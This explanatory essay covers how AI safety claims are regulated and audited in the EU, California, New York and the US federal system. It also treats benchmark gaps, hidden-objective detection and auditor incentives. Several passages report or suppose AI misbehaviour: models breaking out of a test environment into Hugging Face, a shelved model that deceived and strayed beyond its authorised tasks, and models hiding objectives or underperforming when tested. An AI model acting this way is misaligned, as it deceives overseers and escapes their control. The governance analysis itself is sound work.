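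If a company has trained a model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon, it first needs a framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits such risks. The framework defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and outlines the safeguards required for each tier. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model. Within five business days of approving it, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models.

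Next, the company may proceed only if it concludes that the risk is acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for imperfect tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. For example, the company might set a tier at 60 per cent on a test of laboratory skills. The model scores 52 per cent, but the test may understate its ability by 3 points, and better tools could add another 6 after release. The company should therefore plan for 61 per cent and treat the tier as reached. This step is the closest the Code comes to a required level of safety, but the company itself chooses the test, the 60 per cent mark and the size of the margin, and must justify those choices.

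The company then sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the day of release. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would stop holding, and how the company made its decision. This is close to a safety case with its assumptions written out. The company must also supply all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, which makes it harder to report only the favourable ones. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If the model does something suspicious in 10 per cent of runs, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of five samples shows it. The AI Office can get more samples, but only if it asks for them.

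Independent external evaluators must also test the model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to an earlier model. The second applies only if the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and must have no other known difference that materially raises it.

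This exemption resembles the 510(k) route for medical devices and has some of the same weaknesses. The earlier model need not have gone through the Code's risk assessment if it was already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025. A "similarly safe" model that completes the assessment can also serve as the reference for the next model, so small increases in risk could add up over several generations. The Code partly guards against this by barring a model from serving as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

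### What a signature proves

Article 55(2), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows providers to rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. Only the standard will give them a presumption of conformity. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, likewise states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

The difference matters when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the AI Office doubts that a company tested its model's knowledge of biology thoroughly enough. If the company has followed the Code, it can point to that as evidence, but the AI Office can ask for better tests without first overcoming a legal presumption, which it would have to do if the company had followed a cited standard.

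Signing still has practical advantages. CSET mentions a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine*). For models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models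 with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The AI Office does not approve models before release under this process. Each company judges its own model, and the Office has to find any faults. An incident in July 2026 showed that officials may learn of a fault late. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, confirmed that two of its models had autonomously broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know that their model was involved.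 Because reports to the AI Office are confidential, Benifei's complaint does not establish that OpenAI missed this deadline, but it suggests that the Office should not wait for companies to report incidents.

### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more weight on publication. Large developers must publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of those risks. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

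Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes, and the EU could fine it up to $600 million. A Californian fine could still do more damage than its size suggests, because it would be an official finding that the company had broken a public promise, but a company can lower its chance of being fined by promising less in its framework.

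New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian model. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits this prohibition, which would have required companies to reach a safety level, though a vague one.

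Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a different approach by the federal government. An executive order of June 2026 calls for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes that this is a licensing system in practice.

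| Law or policy | Duty to publish | Duty to follow one's own plan | Duty to reach a safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 and the Code | Summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk; the AI Office gets the full documents | Yes, for companies that sign | Risks must be "acceptable" by criteria that the company sets and justifies |
| SB 53 | Framework and a report on each new model | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million | None |
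| RAISE Act | Much as in California | Yes, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations | None |
| US pre-release testing | None | None | None stated, but the government has held back models |

The federal arrangement is the only one of the four in which officials have in practice made decisions before a release, but it is also the hardest to evaluate as a use of safety evidence. In November 2026, the news outlet The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose details of the framework. Companies can't prepare evidence for the test without knowing its pass mark. The secrecy also prevents the public from telling whether a model passed because it is safe or merely because its developer is on good terms with the government.

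### How much companies have promised

Since SB 53 makes companies follow their own frameworks, its effect depends on what the frameworks contain. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0 per cent, if the framework does not mention it, to 100 per cent, if the framework meets it in exemplary fashion. A firm commitment earns more than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

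Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI second with 33, and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
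| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Responsibilities and oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores do not mean that the companies' models are dangerous. The criteria are deliberately ambitious, and the scores measure what a company has written down, so a careful company with a short framework does badly. Nor do the scores measure whether the promised procedures are any good. The ranking also depends heavily on how the assessment is designed. Meta scored 21 per cent here and Google DeepMind 20, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI also helped to write the framework that came third, by the Emirati company G42. Some of the assessed documents are out of date; Anthropic, for example, replaced its framework in February 2026.

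The findings on individual criteria are more useful. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had crossed such a threshold. Several companies measured their risk against that of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a commitment. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds but removed them from the final version. Grok 4, which xAI released between the two versions, exceeded the draft thresholds for cyberattacks.

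The Code could correct some of these weaknesses. One is in having an executive in charge of risk, where the median score was zero. A company that signs the Code can fulfil its commitment on responsibilities by, among other things, giving this job to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for this commitment. A regulator can easily verify the appointment but will have much more trouble finding out whether the executive can stop a profitable release.

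### What public benchmarks leave out

Besides a framework, a company needs tests that measure the right dangers. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked whether popular benchmarks do this. They had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's matches agreed well with those of human experts (Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

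More than 100,000 questions tested whether a model makes things up. Only 31 questions concerned cyberattacks, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 concerned autonomy. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

Seventeen questions provide little evidence. Even if a model failed all of them, and they were a random sample of the dangerous questions in this field, by the 3/n rule it could still answer up to about 18 per cent of such questions. For the 31 questions on cyberattacks, the figure is about 10 per cent.

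Prandi and colleagues also combined the categories into the Code's four dangers and concluded that 88 per cent of the questions bear on harmful manipulation and 0.4 per cent on loss of control. Both figures overstate the coverage. For manipulation, they counted a wrong answer in a school subject as evidence, although only 642 questions concern persuasion or deception directly. For loss of control, 813 of the 844 questions fall under "misalignment", and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories that come up in philosophy exams.

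The zeros are probably right, since exam questions are unlikely to involve self-copying software. But the human check adds little support for them. At the rate the study found, a sample of 597 questions would contain on average about 0.1 on cyberattacks, so the experts can hardly have tested whether the AI judge recognises rare categories.

A more serious limitation is that Prandi and colleagues left out specialised and confidential tests, although they acknowledge that companies use them. In their survey, they found that OpenAI and Anthropic report results from SecureBio, a biosecurity test that is not among the six benchmarks. The study therefore shows that a company can't meet the Code with popular benchmarks alone, but not that the leading companies fail to test for weapons or cyberattacks. The Code already calls for more than popular benchmarks, including attempts by experts to make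 the model misbehave. The finding matters most for the "similarly safe" exemption, which relies on comparing benchmark scores, because two models with equal scores on general knowledge may differ greatly in how much they can help an attacker.

### Whether tests can rule out a hidden objective

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) conclude in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot establish the absence of hidden objectives, however well the tests are designed. If a model has an objective that its developers did not intend and conceals it whenever it is being tested, its test record will look the same as that of a model without such an objective.

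Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The Code lists a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated among the sources of systemic risk. Its definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. The 3/n rule assumes that trials resemble real use, so it fails if a model behaves differently during tests, however many clean trials there are.

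The argument supports a slightly weaker conclusion than its wording suggests. If 10 of 100 new models have a hidden objective and all ten conceal it in tests, all 100 models pass and the developers learn nothing. If only six conceal it, the tests catch four, and six of the 96 models that pass have a hidden objective. The chance that a model has one therefore falls from 10 per cent before testing to about 6 per cent after it passes. Behavioural tests can thus provide some evidence, but more tests of the same kind will not lower the figure further, and nobody knows how many models would conceal such an objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often sufficient for ordinary claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability.

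They also argue that laws around the world now depend on claims that nobody can check. To show this, they examined 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks and estimated how much access to a model each one's accepted evidence assumes, on a scale from asking the model questions, through reading its documentation, to inspecting its internal workings. They compared this with the access that outside evaluators usually get. They used green for claims that evaluators can routinely check, amber for claims they could check with better access arrangements, and red where the necessary access is not in use at scale. Only Singapore's testing programme was rated partly green. SB 53 was rated red and Article 55 amber.

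This part of the paper is much weaker. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They acknowledge that the coding involves judgement, but it also seems inconsistent, since SB 53 and Article 55 have the same access level (behaviour plus documentation) but different colours. They also state that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but the law provides for the fines that Stelling and colleagues cite.

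Seth and Sankarapu tested how far their result depends on disputed codings by changing five amber entries to green. They did this only for claims that tests can settle and left the claims about hidden objectives unchanged, so the overall finding was almost bound to survive. The more important assumption is that the laws require proof about hidden objectives. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, and the Code requires the risk to be acceptable, but neither explicitly requires proof that a hidden objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu concede that legislators may have chosen to regulate companies' procedures because nobody can verify the outcome.

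They propose looking inside the model. In one experiment they cite, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal signals detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. But deception may be rare in real use, in which case most alarms could be false. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers will produce about 95 to 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. In another experiment, teams with tools for studying a model's internal workings were better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without access to the data. This shows that access helps, but not whether the tools or the data made the difference.

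The most serious objection, which Seth and Sankarapu raise themselves, is that such methods could replace one weak form of evidence with another that looks more scientific. A company could train its model to produce the expected internal signals. They therefore propose a voluntary trial in which independent evaluators repeat three kinds of internal test against thresholds set in advance, and publish the result even if it is unfavourable. They estimate that some of this is feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but that the full set of tests is not yet practical for the largest models.

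Another possible reply is to limit the harm a model could do, whether or not it has a hidden objective. Some researchers propose safeguards for this, much as the limit-checker at the waterworks stops a dangerous dose without anybody understanding the AI that chose it. Seth and Sankarapu answer that such safeguards do not establish what the model is like. That is true, but the Code's requirements concern risk, and a company can reduce a risk without knowing its cause. The company would then have to show that its monitoring works.

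### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the evidence in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

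The two findings are compatible because METR attributed the low risk mainly to what the models could not yet do. Stelling and colleagues explain that safety cases for advanced AI usually argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to try. METR gave the first argument more weight than Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

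An inability argument may be sound for one model and fail for its successor. The Code requires a company to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For an inability argument, those conditions should include specific capability levels, and the company should have better evidence about its safeguards before a model reaches them. METR's judgement is an expert's best guess rather than a measurement, so a regulator could reasonably give it less weight than a failure rate from a well-designed trial, although no such trial exists for misalignment.

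The review is also relevant to the duty to publish, because someone who read only the public version would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, since describing a safeguard's gaps could help somebody exploit them. A published summary may therefore be least informative about a company's weakest safeguards.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

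Behavioural tests can reveal a problem that a model does not hide, though they cannot prove that a hidden one is absent. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

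This is good evidence that an internal standard can stop a commercially valuable release, and it partly answers the suspicion that companies treat their frameworks as paperwork. OpenAI also says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But a single case cannot show how often such a standard fails to stop a model it should have stopped, because those failures are much less likely to become public.

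The legal position depends on where OpenAI had written the standard down. If it was part of the framework published under SB 53, releasing the model in breach of it could have led to a fine. If it was only an internal rule, OpenAI could have relaxed it without disclosing the change in California. In Europe, the Code would have barred the release if OpenAI had concluded that the systemic risk was unacceptable, but deception in a test does not automatically make the risk unacceptable.

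OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If OpenAI had kept adjusting the training until a model passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the pass would be weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt. The training might have removed the deceptive behaviour, or it might have taught the model to avoid it only in situations like those tests. To tell the difference, the AI Office would need to know how many versions OpenAI tested and whether it withheld some tests from the people who trained the model.

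## Who checks the evidence and what they can see

To find out how many versions of a model a company tested, an assessor needs access to the company's records, enough knowledge to understand them, and no reason to keep quiet about the findings. Assessors are a safeguard that can fail, and different kinds of assessor tend to fail in different ways.

| Assessor | Who chooses and pays it | What it knows and sees | What happens if it is wrong |
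|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own staff | The provider | Almost everything | The provider may face fines, recalls and lawsuits |
| A private assessor, such as a notified body | Usually the provider | What the provider shows it and what it asks for | It may lose its designation or be sued |
| Company employees who certify on an authority's behalf | The provider pays them, with the authority's permission | Almost everything | They may lose that permission |
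| A public authority | The state | What the law lets it demand, often with few specialists | Politicians and the press may criticise it |

The people who know a system best usually depend on the company that makes it. For example, an engineer who built the applicant-ranking program knows that she hardly tested it on Portuguese applicants, but her manager wants to sell it. Employees who certify products on behalf of a regulator, as some at Boeing do, also work for the manufacturer but have an additional duty to the public. A government official doesn't work for the company but may see little of what it does, as was the case for FDA inspectors who visited a fish processor once a year.

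A private assessor can lose money by refusing a certificate. Suppose it earns €50,000 a year from a provider and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If refusing has an even chance of sending the provider to a competitor, it costs the assessor €125,000 on average. If a false certificate has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered and would then cost the assessor €1 million, issuing one costs only €50,000 on average. An assessor that cares only about money will therefore issue the false certificate. It would refuse if the chance of discovery rose to 20 per cent, or if the provider had no say in who assessed it.

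### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested both remedies together on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers ran it with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study chose and paid a certified private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

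The experiment included all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
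- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of those plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, most of them only just, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The table covers all pollutants.

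| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as non-compliant, about a third of the "compliant" readings under the old system were false, compared with one in twelve under the reformed system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

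About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the reformed system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Pollution that starts far above the limit can fall substantially and still exceed it. For example, at plants whose waste water received no further treatment, one measure of organic pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre (standard deviation 203), against a legal limit of 30. A fall of 0.3 standard deviations, the average for water pollutants, would bring a plant at that level down to about 130, still more than four times the limit. The regulator also gave plants little reason to go further. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a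 reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The evidence on false reports is strong, but the evidence on pollution is weaker because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, at the edge of statistical significance, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the money helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately.

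### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The method should work best for AI assessments that a second auditor can repeat, for example by running the ranking program on the same applications and comparing the error rates. Deciding whether an 8-point gap between German and Portuguese applicants is acceptable takes judgement, and two honest auditors may disagree. Paying them for agreement would reward them for guessing each other's opinion.

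Random assignment also needs enough assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while few organisations can test whether a language model would help someone build a biological weapon. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit audits of AI developers.

Random rechecks deter an auditor with many clients more than one with few. If the authority rechecks 20 per cent of reports, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 11 per cent chance that none of them is rechecked. An auditor who falsifies a single report on an advanced model has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a recheck. In a market with a dozen large developers, the authority would have to recheck nearly every report to deter falsification.

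Finally, Gujarat's plants had reason to fear a truthful report because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Honest audits of AI systems will change little if the authority that receives them does not act.

### New York City's hiring audits

The Gujarat reforms would suit hiring software because many employers use it and the audit calculations are easy to repeat. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before its use, and to publish a summary. The auditor may not have helped to build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, as under the old Gujarat system.

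The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a program selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish this result and meet the audit requirement, but the employer may still be breaking anti-discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Each employer decides whether its own tool is covered, and an outsider cannot tell an employer without such a tool from one that is hiding a bad result. The published ratios are also a poor guide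 to hiring software in general, because employers with bad results have the most reason to decide that the law does not apply to them.

The city's consumer protection agency can demand the missing information, but a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found its enforcement ineffective. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants rarely know how a program ranked them. The Comptroller's review tested the agency's findings by repeating its checks, as the colleges' repeat readings tested the findings of Gujarat's auditors.

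### What TÜV Rheinland missed

A notified body has more legal power than a New York bias auditor, but that power is effective only if the body uses it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants, hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, PIP's managers decided around 2000 to save money by filling some implants with industrial silicone instead of medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants by the time the French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010.

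TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's quality system and design file, and check periodically that PIP followed that system. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, counts 13 checks between 1997 and 2010, none of which found a breach.

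Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the law required of a notified body. The EU court answered that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They must, however, act "with all due diligence" and, once there is evidence that a device may not comply, take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), adds that the role of notified bodies is to protect the people who use the devices, but that national law determines when those people can claim compensation.

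This answer leaves a gap, because an assessor that reads only what the manufacturer shows it may never find the evidence that would oblige it to look further. French courts have narrowed the gap. *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021) held that TÜV Rheinland should have compared the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made. It upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, about €40 million in total. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), noted that accounts open to the auditors showed too few purchases of approved gel for PIP's output, and none in 2004. It found this enough to justify an unannounced visit. It also found that auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary had played down the faults they noticed and that the subsidiary had grown steadily closer to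 PIP.

TÜV Rheinland replies in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP deceived it with a sophisticated fraud, and that its role was to verify procedures, not to test products. Criminal courts did recognise TÜV Rheinland as a victim. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen also write that PIP falsified invoices to make its gel purchases look normal. This account is hard to reconcile with the French finding about 2004, because an auditor needs no special expertise to notice a whole year without purchases.

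TÜV Rheinland also emphasises that the court overturned all or part of the earlier judgments and sent the case to Lyon. But Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the court confirmed the company's responsibility, and one of the court's corrections went against the company. An appeal court had wrongly held that the duty to make unannounced visits arose only in September 2006, although the suspicious purchases were older. Another correction favoured TÜV Rheinland. The Cour de cassation (2023) criticised a lower court for blaming the company for certification from April 2001, even though that court had found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004.

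EU medical-device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act does not mention them.

### What each kind of access can establish

PIP's auditors had plenty of documents but did not check them against anything PIP would have found hard to falsify. An AI assessor can make the same mistake. If a company reports that its language model refused all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test, the assessor might accept the report without checking it against evidence the company would find hard to falsify.

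| Access | What the assessor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the test was well designed and the reports agree with one another | Whether the test took place as described |
| Queries to the model | Whether the model refuses a fresh set of requests | How many earlier versions failed, and whether the model behaves differently outside tests |
| Model weights (the numbers that the model learned in training) | Whether the tested model is the released one, and whether a little extra training removes the refusals | Why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable |
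| Staff interviews | How the company reached its decision, and who objected | Whether the staff have told the whole story |

An assessor who has the weights can also run the kind of internal tests that Seth and Sankarapu propose. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites research that argues a rigorous audit needs more than queries. It also lists the evidence needed to check different safety claims. For example, if a company says that outside experts found no dangerous increase in a user's ability to make weapons, an assessor needs the test protocol, the scope of the test, and the threshold for "dangerous" with the reasons for it. The weights contain none of this, so an assessor with complete access to a model could still be unable to check the company's main safety claim.

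Comparing independent records often reveals more than examining any one of them closely. For an AI company, the equivalent of PIP's gel purchases is the log of its computers. If the log shows test runs that the company did not report, the assessor should ask about them. An interview may also reveal where to look. For example, an engineer might mention a version that the company abandoned, and she is more likely to do so if her managers are not in the room and cannot punish her for it.

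### Automated compliance checkers

Small companies that assess themselves often have no lawyer, and many use free online tools advertised as checking compliance with the AI Act. Most of these tools get even less information than an auditor with documents, because they rely on what the user types. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them, including one from the European Commission. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as model documentation. One questionnaire had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

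None of the tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on prohibited practices and high-risk classification, but only four or five covered any given requirement in Articles 9 to 15. One chatbot running on GPT-4o classified a system as prohibited, but on GPT-5 it correctly classified the same system as high-risk. In another conversation, a checker gave the wrong classification and corrected it after the user objected. A checker that changes its answer so easily might also accept a mistaken objection.

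Tao and colleagues also ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports. On average, about 65 per cent of a report's sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". The share of hedged sentences is a weak measure of quality, since a careful lawyer also hedges when facts are missing. A better report would specify which fact is missing and how the answer depends on it.

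The researchers warn that such tools may create "a false sense of compliance". The danger is plausible, but they studied the tools, not their users, so they did not measure how many users are misled. Many of the questionnaires are designed only to classify a system. It is useful for a provider to learn that its ranking program is high-risk, but the report is not evidence that the program meets the requirements.

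### Trade secrets, security and scarce experts

Proposals for auditing the most advanced AI developers go much further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors with deep, secure access to confidential information. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. The public could use these levels to see how thoroughly an audited developer had been checked.

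Companies object that sharing the evidence would expose trade secrets. That is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason to refuse access to an assessor bound by confidentiality. METR, for example, changed its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring because it saw examples that the public could not see.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a useful compromise for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By default, researchers would publish the tests, code and scoring rules behind a safety claim. If publishing them would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine them, and the public would get a summary explaining what was left out and why. If even confidential review is impossible, the claim could appear only as background and could not support a conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. The panel could also overrule authors who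 ask for more secrecy than they need.

A conference can reject a paper, but the company can still publish the same claim on its own website. A regulator could apply the rule more forcefully by giving no weight to safety evidence that no outside assessor is allowed to see. Companies could still keep their secrets, but they would have to justify a release with other evidence.

The security objection is more serious for model weights, since every copy gives thieves another target. The assessor can avoid making a copy by working on the company's own computers. But the company might then see the test questions and train its next model on them. Both risks would be lower if the assessor controlled a separate system inside the company's data centre during the audit. The assessor should still write new questions for each audit.

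A shortage of experts limits how many assessments any authority can do itself. Suppose 100 assessments a year each take 50 days of expert work. If each expert works 200 days a year, an authority would need 25 full-time experts to do them all, but only five to repeat a random fifth of them. Private assessors could do the first check, as in Gujarat, and the authority's experts could do the rechecks. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period, the people who recheck audits might begin to collude with the auditors, so the authority would also need to rotate its experts among the assessors.

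## Whether compliant systems turn out to be safer

An honest assessor with full access can confirm that a system meets its requirements, but not that the requirements prevent harm. Testing that requires comparing injuries where a regulator enforces the rules with injuries where it does not. Most AI laws are too new for such a comparison. The best evidence comes from workplace safety, where employers have recorded injuries for decades and regulators have sometimes picked employers at random for inspection.

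### Random workplace inspections

California's workplace safety regulator picks some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar, eligible employers that were not picked. The inspected employers had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries, and their injuries cost 26 per cent less. The study detected no loss of sales or jobs and no increase in business closures. At the low end of the 95 per cent confidence intervals, the reductions were 2 per cent for injuries and 8 per cent for costs.

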